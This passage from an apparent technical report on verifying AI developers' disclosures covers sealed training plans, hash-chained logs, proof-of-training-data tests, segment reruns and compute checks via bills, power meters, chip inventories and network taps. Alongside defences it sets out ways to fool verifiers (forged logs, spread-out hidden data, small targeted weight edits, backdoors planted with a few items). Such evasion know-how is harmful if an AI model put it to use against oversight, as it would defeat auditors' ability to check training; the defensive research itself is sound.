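The simplest defence is to number each developer's entries consecutively in the register, so a verifier who receives the opening of entry 15 can see that entry 14 is still closed. These numbers don't show whether entry 14 concerns the same run, so the register can also require a public run number on each entry and allow only one live specification per run. A developer then has to file any second plan for the same run as an amendment to the first.

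Both rules fail if the developer puts all 2,700 plans in one tree, because the register then shows a single root and a single entry. The entry must therefore also reveal the shape of the tree. In Reilly's format, each entry publishes the field names and the separate commitments, but not the values, so an outsider can see that it has only one compute field. The canonical form also helps, because it forbids two elements with the same name. The format should also require the ceiling to be a number, since otherwise the developer could enter another root there.

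A developer could still invent a second run by registering runs 7 and 8 with different ceilings, training one model and reporting the other run as cancelled. Compulsory opening addresses this by requiring the developer to open every entry by a fixed deadline, including those for abandoned runs. An entry it can't open counts against it. The developer would then have to explain why it registered two nearly identical plans and has a log for only one. Abandoned plans can be valuable secrets, so a developer would more readily accept this rule if it could open them to a regulator rather than to the public.

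| Trick | Numbered entries | One live entry per run | Compulsory opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans for one run | Reveal that a second entry exists | Blocks it, except as an amendment | Exposes both plans |
| Many plans under one root | No help | No help | Exposes them if the whole tree must be opened |
| Second plan under an invented run | Reveal an extra run | No help | Exposes the duplicate |
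| Second plan in a subsidiary's name or another register | No help | No help | Works only if the duty covers subsidiaries and other registers |

The last trick is the hardest to stop because it takes place outside the numbered list. The rules can say that only seals in one named register count, so a private timestamp elsewhere is useless as evidence. For subsidiaries, Reilly offers a partial remedy. At least once a quarter, the company signs a statement of which parts of the company the register covers, how it looks for unregistered systems and what gaps it knows of. A developer could sign a similar statement listing every seal that it or its affiliates have made. This wouldn't detect a hidden seal, but if one turned up, the developer would have signed a false statement. Reilly also advises comparing the register with independent evidence such as spending on suppliers.

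Log rules can also force the developer to choose between plans early. If the developer has to post the first entry in the training log within an hour of starting, and that entry has to contain the root of one specification, it must choose on 1 February, before it knows the result. To keep both options open, it would have to maintain two logs and fabricate one of them during training.

### Chaining the log

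The log can grow out of the seal directly. Let E₀ be the root of the specification. Each new entry then includes the hash of the one before:

Eₙ = H(n, Eₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If the developer changes record 3, then E₃ changes, and so do E₄ and every later hash. Once the developer has posted E₅₀₀ on the register, it can't alter any of the first 500 records without contradicting the posted value.

For Heron, the record for each step would contain the step number, the root of the data batch and the number of chips in use. Every 30 minutes, when the engineers save a checkpoint, the record would also contain the checkpoint's root. This root has to cover everything needed to resume training, including the optimiser's state (running averages that the training software uses to set the size of each adjustment) and the position in the data. The weights alone would not be enough to repeat the next step exactly.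 Designs that use zero-knowledge proofs may add roots of intermediate calculations.

The log needs separate counters for steps and entries because training can restart from an earlier step. If a chip fails at step 120,150 and training resumes from step 120,000, the step number goes back but the entry number keeps rising. The 150 lost steps stay in the log, so a verifier can count the compute they used. The log also records amendments. The amendment of 12 March gets its own number on the register, and the next log entry refers to it. At 8,000 steps a day, Heron reaches the first step the amendment affects, step 400,000, about eleven days later.

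A chain is slow to check, because showing that the hash of entry 500,000 covers entry 10 means recomputing almost half a million hashes. If the developer also puts the entries in a Merkle tree like the register's, the proof contains only 19 hashes, or 608 bytes.

The developer has to post the log on a schedule, for example every hour, and include an entry even when the machines are idle. Otherwise a verifier can't tell whether a gap in the log means that the machines were idle or that an entry is missing.

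### Writing the log afterwards

Suppose Heron's developer trains with more data than it declared, then writes a false log for the whole run in May. If it had promised only one seal at the end, it would have had three months to make the false log consistent. With hourly posts, the false log would fail a check immediately because its hashes wouldn't match the values that witnesses signed in February.

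The developer can still rewrite log entries made since the last post, so the posting interval limits how much it can change after seeing the result. For Heron, that limit is about 330 steps with hourly posts and 8,000 steps, or 1.6 percent of the original plan, with daily posts.

A developer determined to cheat would prepare the false log in advance. It could record a smaller training run in the autumn, then post the hashes one by one in spring as if that run were under way. Every post would be on time and every hash would match. Requiring each entry to include the register's latest head doesn't solve this, since the developer can put an old record inside a new entry. The training itself has to depend on something the developer can't predict, such as the data the auditor chooses for the first step in the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Even then, the developer could train the smaller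 model alongside the real one and log the smaller run. Hash chains can't detect this, because the log would accurately describe a run that took place.

A developer could also post 32 random bytes every hour and never write a log. Nobody would notice until a verifier asked for an opening, which is a good reason to ask for a few openings during the run.

### Lost salts and deleted data

A developer that loses a salt can't open the commitment to that field, even if everyone knows what the field contained. The verifier can't tell whether the developer lost the salt or is hiding something. If each field has its own salt, losing one affects only that field. Salts derived from a single key are easier to store, but a developer that loses the key can never open any of the commitments that depend on it.

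The developer can split the key among several trustees, as Punchscan's officials did, so that any three of five could restore it. The developer should be careful about handing over encrypted copies. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin report. If a copy of the salts is encrypted with an older public-key method, an adversary could one day decrypt it and recover fields that the hashes would otherwise have kept hidden.

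Losing a small fraction of the training data can prevent an exact check of much of the training run. Heron uses 30 million tokens, or 30 shards, per step and runs about 166 steps between checkpoints, so repeating the segment between two checkpoints takes nearly 5,000 shards. If the developer has lost one shard in 10,000 at random, the chance that a given segment is complete is 0.9999⁴⁹⁸⁰, or about 61 percent, so about 39 percent of segments could not be checked exactly. If the same losses were all in one place, they would affect only a few segments.

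The law requires some deletions, for instance when a person has the right to have their data erased. Reilly proposes destroying the text and its salt, leaving the commitment in the tree, and adding a dated record of what was erased and on what grounds, without naming the person. The rest of the tree can still be verified. With only one hash per shard, deleting one document would make all the others in that shard uncheckable, which is another reason to give each document its own leaf. The documents most likely to be erased also need independent salts, because anyone with the key can recompute a salt derived from it. Reilly cautions that no jurisdiction has settled whether a developer can keep the commitment and still meet a duty to erase.

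A dishonest developer could erase awkward documents and cite privacy as the reason. The dated records at least show how much it erased and when, and many erasures in the week before an audit would look suspicious.

Checkpoints are the easiest thing to delete safely. Heron's planned run, from 1 February to 30 April, would produce up to 4,272 of them, and their weights alone would fill about 770 terabytes. The developer could keep one checkpoint a day and only the roots of the others. If the training software repeats calculations exactly, a verifier can start from a saved checkpoint, rerun the next half hour of training and compare the root of the result with the recorded root of the deleted checkpoint.

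## Checking a data disclosure

Suppose Heron goes on sale in the EU in June 2027 and its developer publishes the required summary of training data. The summary lists the company's web crawl, some public datasets, licensed archives and synthetic text, and doesn't mention conversations with users. To check the summary, a verifier has to find out whether the dataset the developer now produces is the one it sealed, whether the developer trained Heron on that dataset, and whether it used any other data. Hashes are enough to confirm that the dataset is the sealed one. Checking that Heron was trained on it takes statistical tests and rerunning some of the training, and ruling out other data is even harder.

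### Is this the sealed dataset?

The verifier hashes the files again and compares the results with the Merkle roots in the specification. If they match, nobody has changed the files since 25 January. They would also match if the developer had mislabeled the data before that date, for example by listing users' conversations under "own web crawl".

Someone has to look at the documents to check their labels. If 1 percent of them are users' conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the share is one in a million, a sample of that size has only a 0.03 percent chance, so the verifier has to run a search program over all 60 terabytes. The search takes much less computation than training on the data, but it finds only what the program can recognise.

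### From proof of learning to proof of training data

The idea of repeating training between checkpoints goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The method was meant to settle disputes over who had trained a model, so the paper counts a false proof as a spoof only if producing it takes less computation than the training did. This standard is too weak for a regulator, because a developer that had used forbidden data might be willing to hide it even if doing so took more computation than the original training.

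Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. The developer hands over a training transcript, which consists of the data in the order it was used, the checkpoints, and the code, settings and random seeds needed to repeat the run. For Heron, this would be the opened specification and log, with the files they refer to. The developer must be unable, even with a great deal of time, to find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights if training were done honestly. The verifier must also be able to tell if the checkpoints didn't come from the declared training.

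Repeating the whole training run would be the most thorough check, but a government doing this for every model would need as much compute as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues instead combine a rule about random seeds, a test of every segment that takes little compute, and a rerun of a few segments.

### A seed computed from the data

A developer that trained on forbidden data and wants to present a clean dataset needs a false history that uses only the clean data and ends in the real model. Such a history is easier to construct if the developer can choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Choi and colleagues take both choices away by deriving them from a seed:

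s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, ∘ means joining values end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public program expands s into the starting weights, and another expands it into a shuffled order for the items. The developer trains in that order and holds back the last items for testing.

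Changing one letter in one document changes s, which changes every starting weight and the entire order of the documents. If a developer removes a forbidden document after training, the remaining dataset requires a different order from the one the developer used. The developer can try all 4.3 billion values of s_rand to find one that reproduces the original order, but this would almost certainly fail, because even 20 documents have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

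Choi and colleagues argue informally that a second training history is infeasible to find. A network's internal units can swap places without changing what the network computes, so every model has an enormous number of versions with different weights, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. They have to assume that these versions lie far apart. They note that the argument fails for simple linear models, where training ends near the same weights from any start.

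Heron's developer could compute the seed from the roots of its data trees, which would let a verifier check it without hashing the whole dataset again. But the developer could then try many more seeds by changing the salts in those trees. It would be safer to replace s_rand with a public random value that appears only after the seal, like the stock prices used at Takoma Park. If the developer adds more data during the run, as it did on 12 March, a new seed can fix the order of the added data.

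This scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning. A verifier can still repeat such training on logged answers, but without the protection against a second training history.

### What a model remembers

The seed shows in what order the developer should have used the data. To test whether it did, Choi and colleagues rely on an effect that, to their knowledge, nobody had documented before. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets. For an item d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

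M(d, W) = average loss on held-out items − loss on d

If the average loss on held-out items is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.05, M is 0.15, so the model predicts d better than comparable text it was not trained on.

Their GPT-2 model had 124 million parameters and trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They also studied Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had published the exact data order. On average, M for a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after that segment. The pattern disappeared when they tested a GPT-2 run against a random data order that the run had not used. The pattern was clearer in larger models, and it faded towards the end of training in the smallest Pythia model but not in the largest.

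A verifier can use this to test the declared order. It takes, say, 100 items that the developer says it used in one segment, and counts how many gained more in M during that segment than the median item in the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, the count should be about 50. A count of 65 or more would happen by chance about once in 570 tries. The verifier can also combine the counts from all segments.

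A similar calculation limits how much declared data the developer could have skipped. The verifier finds the range that contains the lowest tenth of gains in M among held-out items. Skipped items should behave like held-out items, so a tenth of them should fall in that range too. If only 2 percent of the segment's items do, the developer can have skipped at most 20 percent of the segment. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit reliably distinguished complete segments from ones with as little as 5 percent missing. For the smallest Pythia model, it was too loose to be useful.

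The tests take little compute because they use a 1 percent sample of the data. For each sampled item, the verifier computes the equivalent of four losses, including those for comparison items, and each loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the item. The tests therefore add 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or 1.3 percent, to the compute used for training. For Heron's pre-training, that is about 75,000 chip-hours, or 18 hours on the developer's 4,096 chips.

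Later work found evidence of this effect in larger models. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The models still predicted items from late in the original training better than items from early in it. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was on the order of 1 in 100 million or less. A verifier could use this to link a model on sale to a sealed run without seeing the model's weights, as long as the developer had shuffled the data.

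### Repeating a segment

Memorisation tests can't reveal undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which items to test. For this it has to repeat a segment, using only the declared data. Choi and colleagues measure the error as

e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

where Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. Dividing by the average distance travelled makes segments comparable. If the recorded weights moved 100 units, the verifier's moved 102, and the two results are 1 unit apart, then e is 1/101, or about 1 percent. The verifier accepts the segment if e is below a chosen tolerance.

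In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single segment of a GPT-2 run, either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent code from GitHub. The memorisation test missed both additions, but repeating the segment revealed them. The weights had also moved unusually far in that segment, so a verifier would have known which segment to repeat.

The table lists the false claims they considered and the checks that expose them.

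| What a false transcript would show | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The starting weights and data order were random | Recomputing the seed |
| One continuous run, when the end belongs to another run | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier data after it |
| Checkpoints from training that never took place | Memorisation test |
| The developer used all the declared data | Memorisation test, then repeating the segment |
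| The developer used no other data | Repeating the segment, if the verifier picks the right one |

Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and leave protecting the developer's secrets to future work. Besides small additions of data, the tests may miss small direct edits to the weights, and a developer might hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported.

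The verifier also needs hardware that can run the segment. If it doesn't have enough, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer rerun the chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments, and they repeat the process until the segment is short enough for the verifier to run. For Heron, even a single step would involve 30 million tokens.

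### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction f of the segments deviate from the declared training and the verifier repeats k segments at random, it finds at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

This assumes that repeating a deviating segment always exposes it. The result depends heavily on how far the deviation spreads. For a run of 1,000 segments:

| Segments repeated | Detection if 100 segments deviate | Detection if one segment deviates |
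|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 29 | 95% | 2.9% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 950 | 100% | 95% |

Heron's pre-training has about 3,000 half-hour segments. By repeating 29 of them, the verifier would use less than 1 percent of the original compute and would probably catch a developer that had mixed undeclared data into a tenth of the run. If only one segment had been altered, the verifier would have to repeat 95 percent of the run to have the same chance of finding it.

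A developer that trains on a large undeclared dataset has to spread it over many segments, so checking a sample of segments is likely to find some of it. But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that a few items can be enough to create a backdoor, so both proof of learning and proof of training data could miss one.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the sampling formula on 405 partly fabricated training runs of small models (up to about 500,000 parameters), repeating ten segments of each run. Pass rates varied with the type of model. When a tenth of the training was fabricated, 31 to 49 percent of runs passed, against a predicted maximum of 35 percent. When three tenths was fabricated, 2 to 4 percent passed, against a predicted maximum of 3 percent.

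The 49 percent came from a group of 45 runs, of which 22 passed. In 21 of these, none of the ten repeated segments was fabricated. The other run passed even though the verifier had picked a partly fabricated segment. The first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine, so the error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 in that case.

The formula also holds only if the developer doesn't know which segments the verifier will pick. Weekly audits can break this condition. If the verifier announces a total of 29 segments and reveals some each week, the developer can cheat safely once all 29 have appeared. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the developer can't use past choices to predict later ones.

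They also point out that genuine segments prove little unless the end of each segment matches the start of the next, and the end of the last matches the finished model. Otherwise a developer could show segments from one run and sell the model from another. Heron's log ensures that consecutive segments match, because it uses a single root for each checkpoint as both the end of one segment and the start of the next.

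### Why honest results differ

Even when the developer has been honest, rerunning a segment of training rarely reproduces the recorded weights exactly, mainly because rounding in long sums depends on the order of addition. That order can change even on one machine. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, explain that software often tests the speed of several versions of an operation just before using it and picks the fastest, which may vary from one time to the next.

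Donaghy and colleagues describe further problems for a verifier who uses different chips from the developer's. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 if the chip rounds once and to 0 if it rounds twice. Chips also differ in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero, and the same seed can produce different random numbers on different makes of chip.

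Donaghy and colleagues fixed all of these details for a 1.6-billion-parameter model, so anyone can repeat any of its training steps on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. However, the training ran at about a fifth of the normal speed.

Ordinary software sometimes gives exact matches too. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), runs with the same seed had identical fingerprints on two machines at step 199. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a less exact result from a team that rebuilt a published run with 150 million parameters. The team used the original seed and set a tolerance of 1 percent on a measure of prediction error, but the rebuilt run differed by up to 4.7 percent during training and up to 2.0 percent at the final step. The original checkpoints came without their training settings, which the team recovered from old scripts, so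 a difference in software could have contributed to the mismatch as well as the chips. A sealed specification that identifies the exact software would remove some of this doubt.

### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance has to be wide enough to accept the errors that arise in honest repetition but narrow enough to reject forgeries. Suliman and colleagues measured both kinds of error for several types of network, using forged transcripts that would falsely show that a disputed document had never been in the training data. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of honest repetition, so a verifier could detect such forgeries by measuring the honest error and setting its tolerance just above it. Some researchers want a tolerance of zero, but Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware and software.

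Tolerances can easily be too wide. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest run. For their image classifier, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. A tolerance of 0.84 allows the two results to be almost as far apart as the weights moved in the whole segment.

*OVIG* describes a more careful method. It compares gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how the loss would change with each parameter, and it works in four steps:

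1. Before the audited training starts, someone trains honestly for a short time and repeats this training on several kinds of chip.
2. At the end of each stretch, they compute the gradient for the same batch of data from the original and the repeated weights, and note the difference for each parameter.
3. They take the largest honest difference for each parameter, record 23 percentiles of these values, and multiply them by three to get the tolerance.
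4. In the audit, the verifier repeats a stretch, computes the same percentiles and rejects the stretch if any of them is over its limit.

A large change to a few parameters might disappear in an average, but the highest percentiles would show it.

The researchers calibrated this method on ten kinds of Nvidia and AMD GPUs. They tested two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). With limits set from the first 100 steps and no safety factor, the method wrongly rejected at most 0.433 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. With the safety factor of three, it caught every case in which the developer had skipped part of a batch, reused an old update, secretly lowered the numerical precision or altered the data.

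They also tested a developer that tries to plant chosen errors in the model without exceeding the verifier's limits. In Qwen3-4B, it succeeded for 86 percent of the chosen errors, both with no check and with a version of Choi and colleagues' memorisation test. That test is useful for confirming that the developer used the declared data in the declared order, but it doesn't protect against small targeted changes.

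Measuring the distance between weights worked well only for short segments. When the verifier compared the weights after every step, none of the chosen errors got through. With segments of 200 steps, 19 percent got through, and with 2,000 steps, all did. Heron's segments of about 166 steps would be near the lower end of this range, while Choi and colleagues used 1,000. OVIG's method let none through even at 2,000 steps. OVIG's researchers ran these comparisons using their own versions of the competing tests.

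In a calculation for a million-step run that fine-tuned 25 million parameters of Qwen3-4B, a five-member committee checks 5 percent of the run, in 25 stretches of 2,000 steps. This adds 14.3 percent to the computation needed for unverified training. Saving evidence only every 2,000 steps reduces storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. By the sampling formula, checking 25 of the 500 stretches would have a 93 percent chance of revealing a deviation that affects a tenth of the run, and a 5 percent chance of revealing one confined to a single stretch.

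False alarms against honest developers also add up over an audit. When the researchers applied limits calibrated on a set of mathematics problems to training on general instructions, they wrongly rejected 1.1 percent of honest segments. If an audit covered 25 segments, each with that risk independently, and a single rejection meant failure, an honest developer would fail about 24 percent of the time. The verifier should therefore calibrate on the kind of data the developer uses and treat one rejection as a reason to look closer. Choi and colleagues suggest repeating the rejected segment several times to see whether the recorded result lies outside the normal spread.

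The limits have to be calibrated honestly, since whoever sets them could make them too wide. Calibration would also be much harder for Heron, whose steps each run across thousands of chips, than for models that fit on one GPU.

### Did the developer train on anything else?

Some data buyers and regulators care most about what a developer left out of its list. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to AI companies for a share of their revenue. The trust would have to verify that its licensees used no other data, because otherwise they could avoid paying for most of what they used.

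Repeating segments of the logged run can expose undeclared data in it. The verifier can rule out further training after the last logged step by comparing the final checkpoint with the weights the developer sells. Neither check covers data the developer used in a separate, unlogged run.

Outsiders who suspect that a developer used their work often try membership inference, guessing from a model's predictions whether a particular text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that this can't serve as proof, because nobody can show how often the method would wrongly implicate a developer. Measuring this would require texts that the developer certainly didn't use but that are otherwise just like the suspect ones. An outsider without the transcript has no such comparison group, but Choi and colleagues' test does, because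 the seed determines a random selection of items to hold out from the same dataset.

The same paper finds three kinds of evidence sound under mild assumptions. Publishers can watermark their texts and test the model for traces of the watermark. They can get the model to reproduce long passages. Or they can add a canary to their pages, which is a string picked at random from many equally likely ones. Suppose a publisher picks one string out of 1,000, publishes it and keeps the other 999 secret. By chance, the published string would be more predictable to the model than all the others only 1 time in 1,000.

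A canary is much like a voter's receipt for the publisher, because the developer doesn't control it. But the publisher has to plant it before the developer collects the data, and the developer may filter it out. If a canary turns up in Heron, the verifier should search the sealed dataset for it before accusing the developer, since another website may have copied the page and the developer may have declared that copy.

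## Checking a compute disclosure

Heron's developer also has to report how much computing the training took. A verifier can estimate this by counting the arithmetic the model needed, or by calculating how much the chips could have done during training. Comparing the two estimates is most useful when their inputs come from different people.

### Counting from the model and from the chips

The count from the model is the rule of thumb for models that use all their parameters on every token:

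FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

The count from the chips is

FLOP = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

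Meta's technical paper on Llama 3 gives the figures needed to check the compute used to train Llama 3.1. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in the 16-bit number format used for training, and reported a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. At about 40 percent, the cluster performs 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so the run needed about 67 days of uninterrupted computing.

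Meta's model card, published with the weights, lists 30.84 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 16,384 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, those chip-hours would have produced 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 percent more than the count from the model. The gap could be innocent, because the run stopped every three hours on average and the chip-hours may include fine-tuning after the main run.

If a developer did the same training but reported 20 percent less, or 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would hide 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13 days of work for all 16,384 chips. A verifier who knew the true chip-hours would calculate an average utilisation of 28 percent instead of the true 35 percent. For a run with many interruptions, 28 percent would be low but believable.

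Baker and colleagues suggest a stricter test. The verifier assumes that the developer used its chips efficiently, and calculates how many chip-hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

At 43 percent utilisation, the highest Meta reported, the true total accounts for 24.8 million chip-hours and leaves 6.1 million unexplained, while the false total leaves 11 million unexplained. This makes the false total easier to detect, but an honest developer would still have to account for a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues would therefore assume a utilisation that similar clusters achieve in practice, and help developers to reach it. Heron's log would account for part of the gap, since it records restarts, repeated steps and idle machines.

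These margins are too wide for models near a legal threshold. Heron's amended plan of 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP is only 6 percent above the EU's threshold, so a verifier couldn't tell from chip-hours whether the model crossed it. The verifier would instead have to confirm the numbers of parameters and tokens by rerunning parts of the training.

### What the simple formula misses

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. For these models, the formula needs the number of parameters used per token. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times as much. A reader can catch this mistake by checking the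 result against the chip-hours. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, and the chips would have had to run at six times their peak speed to reach the higher figure in that time.

The number format also matters. These chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's training. The run reached 35 percent of the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers, or 17 percent of their peak for 8-bit numbers. A developer that declared 16-bit training but used 8-bit numbers could do up to twice as much computation in the same chip-hours.

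The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with those before it, which grows with the length of the text. For a model of Llama 3.1's shape, this work adds about 4 percent to the formula's estimate for texts of 8,000 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the run, and about two thirds for texts of 131,000 tokens.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data require generating text, which uses chips much less efficiently than training does. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya quotes DeepSeek's figure of about 14,800 tokens a second for an eight-chip server running V3. That uses about 14 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak. At the same utilization, Heron would need about 440,000 chip-hours to generate the 1.2 trillion tokens planned for its reinforcement learning. If the developer secretly used those hours for ordinary training, it would get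 about three times as many FLOP. The verifier therefore needs to know what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran.

Discarded runs have the opposite effect, because they use chip-hours without contributing to the final model. Suppose Heron's site used 12 million chip-hours and the developer attributes 8.9 million of them to Heron. At normal utilisation, the other 3.1 million could have provided 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer may say it used them for failed experiments, which the EU generally leaves out of the total. To check this, the verifier would need a log for each experiment as well as for the successful run.

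*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists model expansion as one way to get around a compute threshold. A developer might train a model with 45 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, double its size, and then train it on 3 trillion more. The correct total is 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Applying the formula once to all 15 trillion tokens gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the original size and 8.1 × 10²⁴ with the final size. The verifier therefore has to calculate each stage separately and add the results.

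### Records the developer did not write

Sealing a compute figure doesn't make its inputs more reliable if the developer supplies all of them. If Heron's developer trained on 18 trillion tokens but logged only 15 trillion, it could also reduce the logged chip-hours by one sixth, and the token and chip-hour counts would still agree.

Several kinds of outside record could help:

| Record | What it reveals | Whom the verifier must trust | Does it exist in 2026? |
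|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Type of chips and hours of use | The cloud provider | Yes |
| Power readings | Rough amount of computing at a site | Whoever installs and reads the meters | Yes, for rough estimates |
| Chip inventory | The most computing a site could do | Chipmakers, owners and inspectors | Only in part |
| Log on the chip | Operations performed, or weights in memory | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Not in tamper-resistant form |
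| Network taps | Hashes of the data that chips exchange | Its own devices, and the guards at the site | Components only |

### Cloud and power bills

Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A false count of chip-hours would contradict these records unless the provider helped with the deception. However, each provider's records cover only its own machines, and a developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider to keep such records.

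Bills also don't show what the chips were doing. Ansari reports that classification programs have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work.

Electricity meters can provide evidence even when the developer owns the building. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 16,384 of them use up to about 275 megawatt-hours a day before cooling. At that rate, the 13 hidden days in the Llama example would add about 3,600 megawatt-hours to the meter reading. To convert energy into FLOP, the verifier must know how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy, which depends on the number format, clock speed, temperature and memory use. Ansari found no published study of how often a verifier using power readings would mistake other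 heavy computing for AI training.

Some readings fit more than one kind of work, and Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this. Suppose the reading for server 1 fits either 100 units of training or 200 units of text generation, and the reading for server 2 fits either 200 units of training or 100 of generation. The developer declares 100 units of training on server 1 and 100 of generation on server 2, but actually did 200 units of generation on server 1 and 200 of training on server 2. The declaration fits both readings and hides half the work. The verifier can counter this by rejecting declarations in which the developer could have swapped the servers' tasks and done much more work with the same readings.

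### Chip inventories

Inspectors can use a chip inventory to calculate the most computing a developer could have done. If they confirm that Heron's site has 4,096 H100s and no other AI chips, the site could have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP between 1 February and 31 May at 40 percent utilisation. Heron's amended ceiling is 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the inventory alone cannot rule out a hidden run of more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

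Governments can already trace some chips through customs data, but a full registry would have to track each chip from the factory to its destruction. Ansari expects this registry to need engineering work but no fundamental research. Baker and colleagues propose inspecting random samples of chips along the way, perhaps using cameras and serial numbers that are hard to fake.

Chips could also help prove where they are by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

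### Logging on the chip

Shavit proposed weight snapshots in 2023. They would have to match the developer's training records, so the verifier could read the total compute from those records. Shavit called the proposal a high-level design with unsolved problems and acknowledged that older chips might be impossible to upgrade.

A meter that counts operations would be more direct. H100s already contain counters for FLOP, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's built-in software can access them. The count would also need interpreting, because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. This can raise the total from six FLOP per parameter per token to eight. A chip counter could therefore show 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run like Llama 3.1's, when the standard count is 3.8 × 10²⁵.

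Ansari found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter. One estimate in the review is that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to get it into enough chips. Even if work had begun in 2026, such meters would not be widespread until the early 2030s.

The verifier would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, which is difficult if those companies are in the country it is checking. Baker and colleagues consider the industry's security record mixed at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws are also expensive to fix. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

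### Hashing traffic as it passes

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Financial exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators, and Germany's main stock exchange installed 60 of them in Frankfurt.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. In June 2026 Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, built this idea into a wider system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. It works as follows:

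1. The tap hashes each group of data packets as it passes and sends only the hash to the verifier.
2. A splitter in the outgoing optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends. The developer recomputes the hashes to make sure that no secrets are leaving.
3. The developer stores the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
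4. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
5. The developer supplies the matching traffic to a secure facility at its own site, where computers from both sides check the hashes, repeat the computation and release only a verdict.

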